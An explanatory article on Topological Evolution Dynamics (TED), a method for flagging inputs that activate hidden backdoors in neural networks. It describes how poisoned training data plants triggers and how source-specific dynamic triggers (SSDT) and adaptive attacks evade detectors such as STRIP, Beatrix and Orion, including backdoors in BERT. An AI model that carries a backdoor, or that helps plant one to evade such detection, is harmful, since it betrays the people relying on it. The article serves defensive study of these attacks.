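# Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED): detecting backdoored inputs by their path through a neural network

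## What is a backdoor, and what must a detector of backdoored inputs do?

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) is a method for detecting inputs that activate a hidden backdoor in a neural network. It follows each input through the network layer by layer and flags the input if its path is unlike those of clean inputs with the same predicted class. Mo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (2023) and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

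### A classifier as a chain of layers

Most of the work on TED concerns classifiers, networks that take an input and output one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might sort small photos into ten classes, including "truck" and "dog". The network receives a photo as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation, which is the input to the next layer. In symbols, aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the activation of layer i, wᵢ and bᵢ are its weights and offsets, φ is the non-linear function, and a₀ is the photo itself. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

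A network learns to identify trucks from thousands of labelled photos, without a handwritten rule for what a truck looks like. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the gap between its predictions and the labels. The network can therefore learn any pattern in the photos that helps predict the label, even one a person would consider irrelevant.

Activations in the early layers mostly reflect shallow features such as shape and texture, while those near the end reflect the class. TED depends on this difference and on being able to measure the distance between two photos' activations at any layer, which is possible because activations are vectors.

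### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of a few hundred training photos and changes their labels to "dog". A network trained on the full set still learns to tell trucks from dogs, but it also learns that a white square in the corner means "dog". It classifies an ordinary photo of a truck as "truck", but classifies the same photo as "dog" if the square is added. The square is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is the backdoor. "Truck", the photo's true class, is the source class, and "dog", the class the attacker wants, is the target class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. Its examples include a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker.

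An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning very little of the training data. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a trigger to 200 traffic-sign images from a single class and labelled them as the target class. These images made up 0.5% of the training data. The resulting network assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that class to the target. It also did so for more than half of triggered images from all classes taken together, although the researchers had poisoned only one class. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network assigned 98.7% of these to the target too. They concluded that the network was probably recognising the trigger separately from the object in the picture and choosing the target class on that basis.

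Ordinary testing misses the backdoor. A user who receives a trained network will usually check its accuracy on held-out photos, none of which has a white square in the corner. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a clean network that labelled 93.9% of its test photos correctly and a backdoored one that labelled 92.5% correctly. The backdoor worked on every triggered photo. A gap of 1.4 percentage points would alarm few users, and most would have no clean version of the network to compare. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs, which the usual performance measures tend to show, from backdoor poisoning, which affects only a small set of inputs.

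The attacker needs some control over the training process. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes three common situations that provide it: the user downloads a dataset, hands training over to an outside platform, or downloads a finished model. The attacker has more freedom, and the user less, in each successive case. A user who downloads a dataset can still clean it before training, but TED is meant for users who download a finished model and may never see the data behind it. A backdoor does not strictly require poisoned data, either. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who edit a model's weights directly, and some who flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it.

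### Kinds of trigger, kinds of victim

The white square is a static trigger, meaning that every poisoned photo carries the same pattern. With a dynamic trigger, the pattern differs from photo to photo because the attacker computes it from the photo itself, often using a second network trained alongside the classifier. For a photo x, a static trigger adds a fixed pattern δ, while a dynamic trigger adds g(x). In stricter designs, the pattern made for one truck does not activate the backdoor when pasted onto another. This defeats defences that search for a single pattern that makes the classifier label every photo a dog. Static triggers can also be hard to see, since an attacker can blend one into the whole image so faintly that a person would overlook it.

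Attacks also differ in which inputs they affect. In a source-agnostic attack, the square makes the network classify any image as a dog. A source-specific attack works only on chosen source classes, so the network might classify a truck with the square as a dog but still classify a cat with the square as a cat. Tang and colleagues gave the example of a face-recognition system in which the trigger makes one corrupt administrator pass for the chief executive but doesn't change how the system identifies anyone else.

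To build a source-specific backdoor, the attacker prepares one batch of truck photos with the square and the label "dog", and another of photos from other classes with the square and their correct labels. The photos in the second batch are called laundry samples (Tang and colleagues called them cover images). Because they show cats and ships with the square but without the label "dog", the network can't fit the training data by linking the square alone to that label. It has to combine the square with the look of a truck. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%. The network classified 97% of triggered images from the source class as the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

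*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats laundry samples as a general way to weaken the signal that a trigger leaves inside a network. Attackers can use them even when the trigger is meant to work on every class, by leaving the true labels on some of the triggered training photos.

An input can therefore contain the trigger without being malicious. The network correctly calls the cat with a white square a cat, so a detector that flags this image raises a false alarm. The detector has to tell whether the trigger has worked, not just whether it is present. The TED paper tests this with its own attack, SSDT, which is both source-specific and dynamic.

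### Judging the model, the label or the input

Defenders can look for a backdoor at three levels. A model-level detector determines whether the network as a whole has a backdoor. One way to build it is to train a second classifier on a large collection of clean and backdoored networks. A label-level detector also identifies the target class. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for a pattern that would make the network classify every photo as a dog, does the same for every other class, and flags a class if an unusually small pattern is enough. An input-level detector determines whether an individual photo is backdoored.

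Suppose a label-level detector has correctly identified "dog" as the infected label. The network's owner now knows to distrust that answer, but most of the photos that get it really do show dogs. As Mo and colleagues point out in the TED paper, the owner still can't tell which inputs under the infected label are malicious. An input-level detector can identify them, so the owner can keep using a suspect network by blocking the bad photos and letting the others through. Le and colleagues liken this kind of detector to a firewall. It leaves the backdoor in place, though, and adds some computation to every prediction. Removing the backdoor would be the cleaner solution, but Mo and colleagues set it aside because it requires further training, which they consider unsuitable for models already in use.

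### What the defender has to work with

TED assumes that the defender has full access to the network, including the output of every intermediate layer, and a small number of clean photos with correct labels. These photos form the reference set (the papers call it the validation set). TED compares each new input with them as examples of normal behaviour. In their main test on ten classes of everyday objects, Mo and colleagues used 20 photos per class, 200 in all.

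The defender had no influence over the training, does not know what kind of attack to expect, and does not even know whether the network has a backdoor. If the network is clean, every flag is a false alarm, so a practical detector must flag few inputs on clean networks too. The attacker in the TED paper, by contrast, controls the whole training process and knows the existing defences.

TED requires a set of clean samples and access to the network's layers. Clean samples are a standard assumption in the field, according to Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. They object to defences that need clean samples from the original training data, which somebody who downloads a model will seldom have, and find it more reasonable to require fresh samples of the same kind. TED meets this requirement, because Mo and colleagues drew their reference photos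 from the test portion of each dataset. Access to the layers is the harder condition to meet. A customer who can reach a model only through a company's web interface sees only the final answer, and so cannot run TED.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 photos. In 100 of them, a white square makes it label a truck as a dog, and the other 900 are harmless. A detector might sort the photos as follows.

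| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision (P) is the share of flags that are right, 90 out of 135, or about 67%. The F1 score, 2 × P × TPR / (P + TPR), is high only when both precision and TPR are high. Here it is about 0.77.

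Precision and F1 depend heavily on the share of inputs that are malicious. In the main tests of the TED paper, half were. With that mixture, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 95%. If one photo in a thousand were malicious, which is probably still more than a system in everyday use would receive, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision below 2%, and nearly all flags would be false alarms. The published precision and F1 figures therefore reflect the test mixture as much as the detector. TPR and FPR do not depend on the share of malicious inputs, but FPR does depend on which harmless inputs are tested. Mo and colleagues report one FPR for clean photos and another for photos with a trigger that did not work.

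All of these numbers also depend on a threshold. A detector like TED scores how suspicious each input is, and somebody has to choose how high a score must be for the input to be flagged. In their comparison of detectors, Mo and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean photos would exceed it. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Le and colleagues count anything under 0.7 as a failure.

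A detector can have a good AUROC and still use a bad threshold. In one of Le and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, a rival detector called IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.91 but an F1 score of only 0.36. It mostly scored malicious inputs higher than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

### The test images

Work on TED repeatedly uses three image datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* provides 60,000 colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and dogs. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 photos of road signs in 43 classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, which makes it the hardest of the three, and Le and colleagues ran only a handful of attacks on it because of the computation required. The number of classes also determines how much clean data a defender needs. Five reference photos per class means 50 photos for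 CIFAR-10, 215 for GTSRB and 1,000 for TinyImageNet.

These images are small by current standards, but testing on them is common. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. When the reviewers ran some of the defences themselves, many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, because they either left the backdoor working or greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean photos.

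## Why did TED's authors stop relying on distances between features?

Detectors that judge individual inputs existed years before TED. Most assumed that a photo of a dog and a photo of a truck with a white square would produce different activations somewhere inside a backdoored network, even though it classifies both as "dog". A detector would then need only the right layer and the right measure of distance to tell them apart. Mo and colleagues describe this as separability in a metric space, which is a set of points with a rule for the distance between any two of them. The points here are activations, usually from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

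The assumption held for the earliest backdoors. When Tang and colleagues plotted penultimate-layer activations from a network with a source-agnostic backdoor, the triggered photos were well separated from clean photos of the target class. But when they made the backdoor source-specific by adding cover images to the training data, the two groups overlapped. The plot reduced the activations' many dimensions to two, so the overlap did not prove that the groups were inseparable, and Tang and colleagues later built a detector that could separate them.

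### How four earlier detectors work

Mo and colleagues tested that detector, called SCAn, along with STRIP, SentiNet and Beatrix. STRIP and SentiNet look for a trigger strong enough to control the prediction whatever surrounds it, rather than measuring distances between activations. Mo and colleagues treat this reliance on a strong trigger as another form of the same assumption.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming photo with up to 100 clean ones and checks how confident the network's prediction is for each blend. Blending a truck with a ship or a cat should make the prediction less confident. But if the truck photo contains a trigger, such as a white square that makes the backdoored network answer "dog", the network will confidently answer "dog" for nearly every blend. STRIP scores each photo by the average entropy of the predictions, H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,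 where N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for blend n. H is zero if the network is certain about every blend, and about 3.3 if it always splits its prediction evenly among ten classes. STRIP flags photos with low H. On CIFAR-10, with a static trigger, the highest entropy among 2,000 triggered photos was below the lowest among 2,000 clean ones.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the part of a photo that most influenced the prediction, pastes it onto clean photos and counts how many take on the same label. A white square changes most labels, while a truck's wheel changes few. A large patch can also change a label just by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with the patch replaced by noise.

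SCAn treats each penultimate-layer activation r as a sum, r = μ + ε, where μ is the identity of the class and ε is the variation within it, such as lighting or pose. Tang and colleagues assume this variation follows the same distribution in every class, so they can estimate it from clean photos of all classes together. An infected class contains two groups with different identities, in this case real dogs and disguised trucks. SCAn tests whether two groups explain the activations in a class significantly better than one.

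In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued that dynamic triggers make the average activations of the two groups less distinct, and SCAn relies mainly on that difference. They also found that about 60% of features did not follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution that SCAn assumes. Their own detector, Beatrix, measures which features are active together. For every pair of features in a layer, it multiplies their activations and adds up the products, which gives a table called a Gram matrix. It does the same with higher powers of the activations, then measures how far a photo's values are from those of clean photos in its predicted class. Against dynamic triggers, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.37 for the best earlier detector.

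### An attack that combines two tricks

By 2022, defenders had one detector for source-specific triggers and another for dynamic ones. In their conference slides, Mo and colleagues asked how these would perform against a "bag-of-tricks". Their answer was SSDT (Source-Specific and Dynamic-Triggers), an attack in which the attacker trains the classifier and the trigger generator together to meet four goals at once.

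- **Photos without a trigger keep their correct labels.** As with other backdoors, this keeps accuracy tests looking normal.
- **A truck with the trigger made for it becomes a "dog".** The pattern differs from truck to truck and is not confined to one spot, so SentiNet has no patch to cut out.
- **A cat or a ship with its own trigger keeps its correct label.** This is the job of the laundry samples. They bring the activations of malicious photos closer to normal ones and remove the dominance that STRIP and SentiNet look for.
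- **A photo with a trigger made for a different photo keeps its correct label.** Pasting or blending a trigger onto another photo stops it from working, even if both photos show trucks.

On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network classified 98.4% of triggered photos from the source class as the target. It correctly labelled 93.7% of clean photos, compared with 94.5% for a network without a backdoor. It also correctly labelled 93.4% of triggered photos from other classes. Its accuracy was lowest on photos that carried another photo's trigger, at 89.6%.

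### What the four detectors caught

Mo and colleagues gave each detector 1,000 clean images to learn from and to set its 5% threshold. They then tested it on 4,000 images: 2,000 malicious, 1,000 clean, and 1,000 with a trigger that did not activate the backdoor. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Malicious, MNIST | Malicious, CIFAR-10 | Malicious, GTSRB | Triggered but harmless, MNIST | Triggered but harmless, CIFAR-10 | Triggered but harmless, GTSRB |
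|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| SentiNet | 2.75 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| SCAn | 44 | 36.5 | 99.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Beatrix | 82.5 | 90 | 100 | 4.27 | 46.65 | 62.55 |

Flagging 5% of the images at random would catch about 5% of the malicious ones, and SentiNet did roughly that well. STRIP did worse, probably because blending destroys SSDT's triggers. Malicious images were less likely than clean ones to give the confident predictions that STRIP uses to identify attacks. TED caught every malicious image in these tests.

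### Did all four fail?

Mo and colleagues write that SSDT "can invalidate all SOTA detectors", meaning all state-of-the-art ones. Their own figures support something narrower.

The results for STRIP and SentiNet were predictable from earlier work. Gao and colleagues had warned that a trigger tied to certain classes might evade STRIP, and placed such attacks outside the threats it was meant to handle. Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet for triggers that occupy one small part of a photo and work on any photo, and SSDT's triggers do neither. Tang and colleagues had already defeated both detectors with a source-specific attack that used a static trigger. Even when they gave STRIP a large advantage by blending inputs only with photos from the class the attacker was using, it had a false positive rate of 54.2% on traffic signs at the threshold that caught 95% of malicious inputs.

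SCAn did well on GTSRB. It caught 99.5% of malicious photos and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 97.25%, against 98.63% for TED. Mo and colleagues point to SCAn's poor results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but do not explain the good one. Road signs may suit SCAn. Tang and colleagues name traffic-sign recognition as a task where lighting and pose vary in the same way for every class, which is less obviously true of the trucks and dogs in CIFAR-10. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because SCAn did well on CIFAR-10 when Mo and colleagues tested it against a source-specific attack with a static trigger, catching 99% of malicious photos with a false positive rate below 0.5%.

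These percentages don't show that SCAn needs roughly 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more. Ma and colleagues observe that an intruder could get past a login system dozens of times before then.

Beatrix caught most of the malicious images on all three datasets, but it raised too many false alarms. It flagged only about 4% of clean images, and nearly all the excess came from triggered images that did not activate the backdoor. Beatrix evidently detected the trigger in many of these images but could not distinguish them from images where the trigger had activated the backdoor.

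Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the detector is for. Ma and colleagues wanted to determine whether an input "will trigger a malicious behavior", so by their standard the flag is an error. But the slides by Mo and colleagues describe this level of detection as finding "whether a sample carries trigger or not", and by that standard flagging these images was correct. The choice of standard changes the ranking. If the test had required detectors to catch every triggered image, Beatrix would have caught about 88% on GTSRB and 76% on CIFAR-10. TED, which lets most harmless triggered images through, would have caught about two-thirds. Beatrix would still have come second on MNIST, with 56%.

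An operator's preference probably depends on the trigger. Gao and colleagues give the example of black-rimmed glasses that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody with more privileges. Many innocent people wear glasses like that, and locking them out would be a nuisance if their glasses didn't activate the backdoor. SSDT's triggers come from a generator that only the attacker has, so a photo is very unlikely to contain one by accident. Most operators would want to know about such a trigger even if it had no effect.

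The tests show that none of the four detectors is reliable against SSDT on all three datasets. They are weaker evidence against distance itself, because all four detectors use either the network's output or its late layers, and their failures could come from how they measure or from which layers they use. TED changed both. It follows the input through many layers, and at each one it still measures distances, but only to sort the reference photos and record the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. Mo and colleagues chose ranks because activations at different layers have different numbers of dimensions, so a distance of 5 may mean something quite different at one layer than at another.

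### Earlier methods that read several layers

Methods that looked at more than one layer already existed before December 2023. Abbasi and colleagues describe a family of checks, based on the 2020 method Deep k-NN, that compare a sample's neighbours at several layers with its claimed label. Three other methods from 2022 and 2023 are similar to TED in different ways.

In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted six kinds of backdoor in BERT, a 12-layer language model, which they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. At each layer, they measured how well distance alone separated malicious sentences from clean ones. The best layer depended on the attack, so a defender who does not know the attack cannot know which layer to use. For an attack called RIPPLES, the AUROC was 0.99 at the sixth layer but only 0.52 at the last, barely better than chance.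 For a backdoor triggered by a rare word, it was 0.54 at the first layer and a perfect 1 from the seventh to the eleventh.

Their detector, DAN, therefore uses every layer. At layer i it computes Mᵢ, the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest class centre. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which clean inputs vary a lot. DAN then rescales Mᵢ to (Mᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of Mᵢ for clean inputs, and takes the largest value across all layers. In the sentiment test it missed 0.51% of malicious sentences on average and wrongly rejected 6% of clean ones. The rescaling makes distances from different layers comparable, so the problem Mo and colleagues solved with ranks already had another solution.

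In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) found something similar in image classifiers. They took the average activation of clean photos of the target class at each layer and measured how closely other photos' activations pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity). In the second half of the network, clean photos of the target class began to approach this average earlier than malicious photos did. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest at some critical layer, which was not always the layer that most detectors use. In one network trained on road signs, the two groups looked alike by the end of the feature layers, because the malicious photos had also approached the average by then.

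Jebreel and colleagues find the critical layer without any malicious photos by looking for the layer at which clean photos make their biggest jump towards their class average. They add up a new photo's similarities at that layer and the two before it, and flag the photo if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean. Against six attacks, this caught an average of 98.1% of malicious photos on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%. The six attacks included dynamic triggers but no source-specific attack, so it is unclear how the method would handle SSDT.

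The detector closest in spirit to TED is *Orion*, which Huang, Wang and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2023. Months before TED, they explicitly rejected the assumption that malicious and clean inputs separate in a late layer. They attached small classifiers, called side networks, to several intermediate layers and trained them on clean photos without changing the original network. Each side network classifies the input using the layers up to that point. A clean photo of a dog tends to get the same label from the early layers onwards, while a photo of a truck with the trigger may be labelled "truck" at first and "dog" by the end.

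Orion's score combines three signs of such a change of answer: how far the side networks' outputs are from the final one, how much they change from one side network to the next, and how confident the side networks are when they disagree with the final label. The early answers can also be used to guess the true class. This guess was right about 80% of the time for static triggers that worked on every class, but only 20% of the time for a source-specific attack.

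Huang and colleagues tested Orion on an attack designed to make malicious and clean activations look alike in the late layers. On CIFAR-10, Orion's F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.10 for Beatrix and less than 0.01 for SCAn. This attack arguably tests the separability assumption more directly than SSDT does, and the two older detectors did far worse on it. Orion also scored above 0.98 on CIFAR-10 against a source-specific attack and a dynamic one, though Huang and colleagues did not test an attack that was both. They then trained a backdoored network to fool its own side networks. Orion's F1 score dropped to 0.07 when the defender used the attacker's side networks, but stayed at 0.97 when the defender trained new ones on private data.

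The side networks are also Orion's main inconvenience. In *Evolution Is Also You Need*, a seminar comparing the two methods, 李 (2024) objected that they take a lot of computation to train, that the defender has to choose their number, their positions and the weights in the score, and that they are hard to fit to complex models such as language models. The complaint about computation looks overstated, since Huang and colleagues report 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data on one graphics card. The choices are a bigger burden, since on CIFAR-10 Orion worked best with four to six side networks and worse with more or fewer.

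TED does not need side networks, because it computes ranks from the reference photos without training anything inside the network. It also keeps the whole list of ranks, whereas DAN keeps only the most unusual layer and Jebreel and colleagues use three neighbouring layers. The published tests do not show how much each of these differences helps. Mo and colleagues compared TED with DAN only on text, and they neither tested nor cited the other two methods. They did not test any of the three against SSDT.

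All of these detectors, including TED, also depend on the activations or predictions of a network that an attacker may have built. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) see this dependence as the underlying weakness of defences that diagnose a model from the inside. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, they propose checking the model's answers with a separate model that the attacker has not touched.

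## How does TED score an input?

By the last layer of a backdoored network, a clean dog image and a truck image with a trigger can have very similar activations, but they reach them by different paths. In the early layers, the truck still resembles other trucks because the trigger, a small square in the corner, changes little. The trigger takes effect only deeper in the network, where it moves the truck's activation close to those of dogs. The clean dog tends to have other dogs nearby from early on, and they get closer in later layers. Mo and colleagues call the dog's path stable and the truck's path bumpy.

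TED measures this difference using clean reference photos. At every layer, it finds the reference photo of the input's predicted class that is nearest to the input, then counts how many reference photos of other classes are closer. For the clean dog, there should be few or none. The truck's predicted class is also "dog", so TED finds the nearest dog for it too, but many photos of trucks and other classes will be closer until the trigger takes effect. The defender doesn't need to know that the photo shows a truck.

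This comparison is also why TED lets most harmless triggered photos through. If a photo of a cat contains the square but the network still labels it "cat", TED compares it with photos of cats. It resembles them both in the early layers and at the end, so its path should be ordinary.

Mo and colleagues base their expectation about clean photos on earlier research, which found that trained networks pull samples of the same class into tighter clusters and push different classes apart. Their expectation about malicious photos began as a conjecture, but it fits what they later saw on two harder datasets, celebrity faces and a subset of ImageNet. There, malicious photos varied more on their way to the predicted class, while clean photos and harmless triggered ones approached it steadily from the network's early layers to its late ones.

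### From activations to ranks

Suppose the classifier has c classes, the defender has m clean photos of each, and TED uses n of the network's layers. The reference set then contains c × m photos. TED computes the ranks as follows.

1. Run each reference photo through the network once and store its activation at each of the n layers.
2. Run the new input through the network, keeping its activations and the predicted class.
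3. At each layer, compute the distance from the input's activation to every reference activation, and sort the reference photos from nearest to farthest.
4. Find the first photo of the predicted class in the sorted list. Its position is the input's rank at that layer.
5. Put the ranks in order of layer to form the rank trajectory, (K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ).

In the notation used here, Le and colleagues define the rank as Kᵢ = min{k : y(vₖ) = ŷ}, where vₖ is the k-th nearest reference photo at layer i, y(vₖ) is its true label, and ŷ is the class the network predicted for the input. They use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, but the algorithm accepts any measure of distance.

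The TED paper and Le and colleagues describe selecting neighbours by their true class, while the conference slides by Mo and colleagues describe selecting them by the class the network predicts. The two rules differ only for reference photos that the network misclassifies.

### An example with six reference photos

An example network has four layers and three classes (dog, truck and cat), with two reference photos of each class. It labels two new photos "dog". One is a clean photo of a dog, and the other is a photo of a truck with the trigger. At the third layer, the sorted lists might look like this.

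| Position | Nearest to the clean dog | Distance | Nearest to the triggered truck | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog B | 1.1 | Truck A | 2.0 |
| 2 | Dog A | 1.4 | Truck B | 2.3 |
| 3 | Cat A | 2.9 | Dog A | 2.6 |
| 4 | Cat B | 3.3 | Cat B | 3.8 |
| 5 | Truck B | 4.7 | Dog B | 4.1 |
| 6 | Truck A | 5.0 | Cat A | 4.4 |

The nearest photo to the clean dog is another dog, so its rank is 1. Two trucks are nearer to the triggered truck than any dog is, so its rank is 3. Dog B, in fifth place, doesn't affect the truck's rank because only the nearest dog counts. TED repeats this at every layer to get the two trajectories.

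| Photo | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered truck | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

At layer 1, one photo of another class, perhaps a cat with similar fur, is closer to the clean dog than either reference dog is. At every later layer, a reference dog is nearest. For the truck, all four reference photos of trucks and cats are closer than either reference dog at layers 1 and 2. At layer 4, the last layer, the clean dog and the truck both have a rank of 1, so a detector that used only that rank could not tell them apart.

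A rank of 5 is the highest possible here. The reference set has m photos of the predicted class and cm − m photos of other classes. If all the photos of other classes are nearer to the input, the nearest photo of the predicted class has rank cm − m + 1, which is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 in the example. For CIFAR-10 with 20 photos per class, the highest possible rank is 200 − 20 + 1 = 181.

Mo and colleagues show CIFAR-10 ranks for one dynamic-trigger attack on an axis that runs to 400. Given the rank limit, that plot probably comes from a larger reference set than the 200 photos listed in their appendix. They mention 1,000 clean images in their comparison of detectors, which would put the limit at 901.

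If a layer's activations had nothing to do with class, the order of the reference photos would be random, and the first photo of the predicted class would appear on average at position (cm + 1)/(m + 1). For CIFAR-10 with 20 photos per class, that is about 9.6. A clean dog photo can therefore have a rank of about 10 at an early layer without anything being wrong, but a rank of 100 means that its activations are close to those of other classes and far from those of dogs.

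### From a trajectory to a score

TED uses an outlier detector to decide which trajectories are unusual. It computes a rank trajectory for each reference photo and fits the detector to all cm trajectories.

The search for a reference photo's nearest neighbour has to exclude the photo itself. Its distance from itself is zero, so it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour, and nearly every reference trajectory would be 1, 1, 1, 1. The pseudocode in the TED paper excludes the photo when finding the nearest member of the class, but not from the sorted list used to find that neighbour's rank. Taken literally, this makes a reference photo's ranks one higher than those of a new photo in the same place. Excluding the photo from both steps corrects this.

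The pseudocode also uses the network's prediction for each reference photo, even when the prediction is wrong. At its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photos, the SSDT network would misclassify about 13 of 200 reference photos. A cat photo that the network misclassifies as a dog may well lie near other cats in the early layers and near dogs only in the later ones, much like a malicious photo. The detector therefore has to handle some odd trajectories even when the reference set is clean.

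Mo and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) as the detector, with the implementation from PyOD, an open-source Python library for finding outliers. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first direction captures as much of the variation as possible, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being at right angles to all the earlier ones. Here each point is a trajectory, so a network with 17 layers gives points in 17 dimensions and up to 17 directions.

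The calculation itself is set out by Zhao, in *Source code for pyod.models.pca*. By default, the code first standardises the ranks at each layer by subtracting the clean average and dividing by the clean standard deviation. If z is the standardised trajectory, its score is

s = Σⱼ ‖z − vⱼ‖ / pⱼ,

where vⱼ is the j-th direction, written as a vector of length 1, and pⱼ is the share of the clean variation along it. The vertical bars stand for Euclidean length. A higher score means a more unusual trajectory. The division by pⱼ gives more weight to directions in which clean trajectories hardly vary, because Zhao expects outliers to be more obvious there.

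The six trajectories in the example are too few for a sensible fit, so we assume that clean ranks average 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2 at the four layers, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. We also assume that ranks at different layers vary independently. Each direction can then be a single layer that accounts for a quarter of the variation. After standardization, the clean dog's trajectory is (0, −1, −1, −0.5) and the truck's is (3, 7, 3, −0.5). The formula gives the dog a score of about 34 and the truck about 126. A photo with exactly average ranks would score 16.

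The truck had a rank of 5 at both of the first two layers, but after standardisation this becomes 3 at the first layer and 7 at the second. Clean ranks vary more at the first layer, so a high rank is less unusual there. TED can therefore give less weight to early layers that carry little information about class, without anyone having to choose which layers to rely on.

Standardisation probably matters more than the PCA. The documentation describes the score as a distance to the surface formed by the chosen directions, but the code measures the distance from z to the tip of each vector vⱼ. Every tip is one unit from the average trajectory, so each distance differs from the length of z by at most 1. For a trajectory far from the average, the score is therefore roughly a constant times the length of z. It depends mainly on how far the ranks are from their clean averages and only slightly on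 the pattern of the differences.

Le and colleagues instead describe the scoring step as a reconstruction error. In their version, PCA keeps only the main directions, rebuilds the trajectory from them and measures how much is missing. This is a common way to find outliers, but PyOD calculates its score differently. By default it keeps every direction, so rebuilding the trajectory would leave no error.

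### Setting the threshold

The last step is to choose how high a score must be for TED to flag the input. The TED paper sets this threshold with a reject parameter, α, but its explanation is confusing. It describes a threshold that "preserves the 1−α percentage of the principal components", as though α controlled how many directions the PCA keeps.

In the library, α has no effect on the directions. PyOD's *API CheatSheet* calls the parameter "contamination" and defines it as the proportion of outliers in the data used for fitting. The code scores all the reference photos and sets the threshold so that this proportion of them counts as outliers. Mo and colleagues use 5% by default, so with 200 reference photos, the 10 with the highest scores count as outliers. TED flags any new input that scores above the threshold. The slides are consistent with this reading, since they equate α with the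 share of false positives.

TED should therefore flag about 5% of new clean photos, whether or not the network has a backdoor. The rate won't be exactly 5%, because the threshold comes from the same few photos that the detector learned from. With a small reference set, the threshold also depends on only a few scores. If the defender has 50 photos, for example, 5% is only two or three.

Mo and colleagues also tried flagging an input only if its score is more than four standard deviations from the mean of the clean scores, rather than rejecting a fixed share. On CIFAR-10, this rule flagged 0.7% of inputs to a clean network and caught 92.4% of malicious inputs to a network with the SSDT backdoor. In everyday use, where malicious inputs are rare, this would often be better than rejecting 5% of clean images.

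TED uses one detector and one threshold for all classes, whichever rule the defender picks. Some classes may naturally have more erratic trajectories than others, and Mo and colleagues later switched to class-specific detectors in TED-LaST.

### Why TED uses ranks

Distances at different layers are hard to compare because the layers differ in size. In the small network that Mo and colleagues used for MNIST, the first convolutional layer outputs 32 × 24 × 24 = 18,432 numbers and the second outputs 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096. Suppose two photos differ by 0.1 in each of these numbers. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.1 × √18,432, or about 13.6, at the first layer but only 6.4 at the second, although the photos are no more alike there.

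Ranks run from 1 to cm − m + 1 at every layer, whatever the layer's size. They stay the same under any change to a layer's distances that preserves their order, such as multiplying them all by 10. But if only some of the numbers in an activation become larger, those numbers count for more in the distance, and the order of the neighbours can change.

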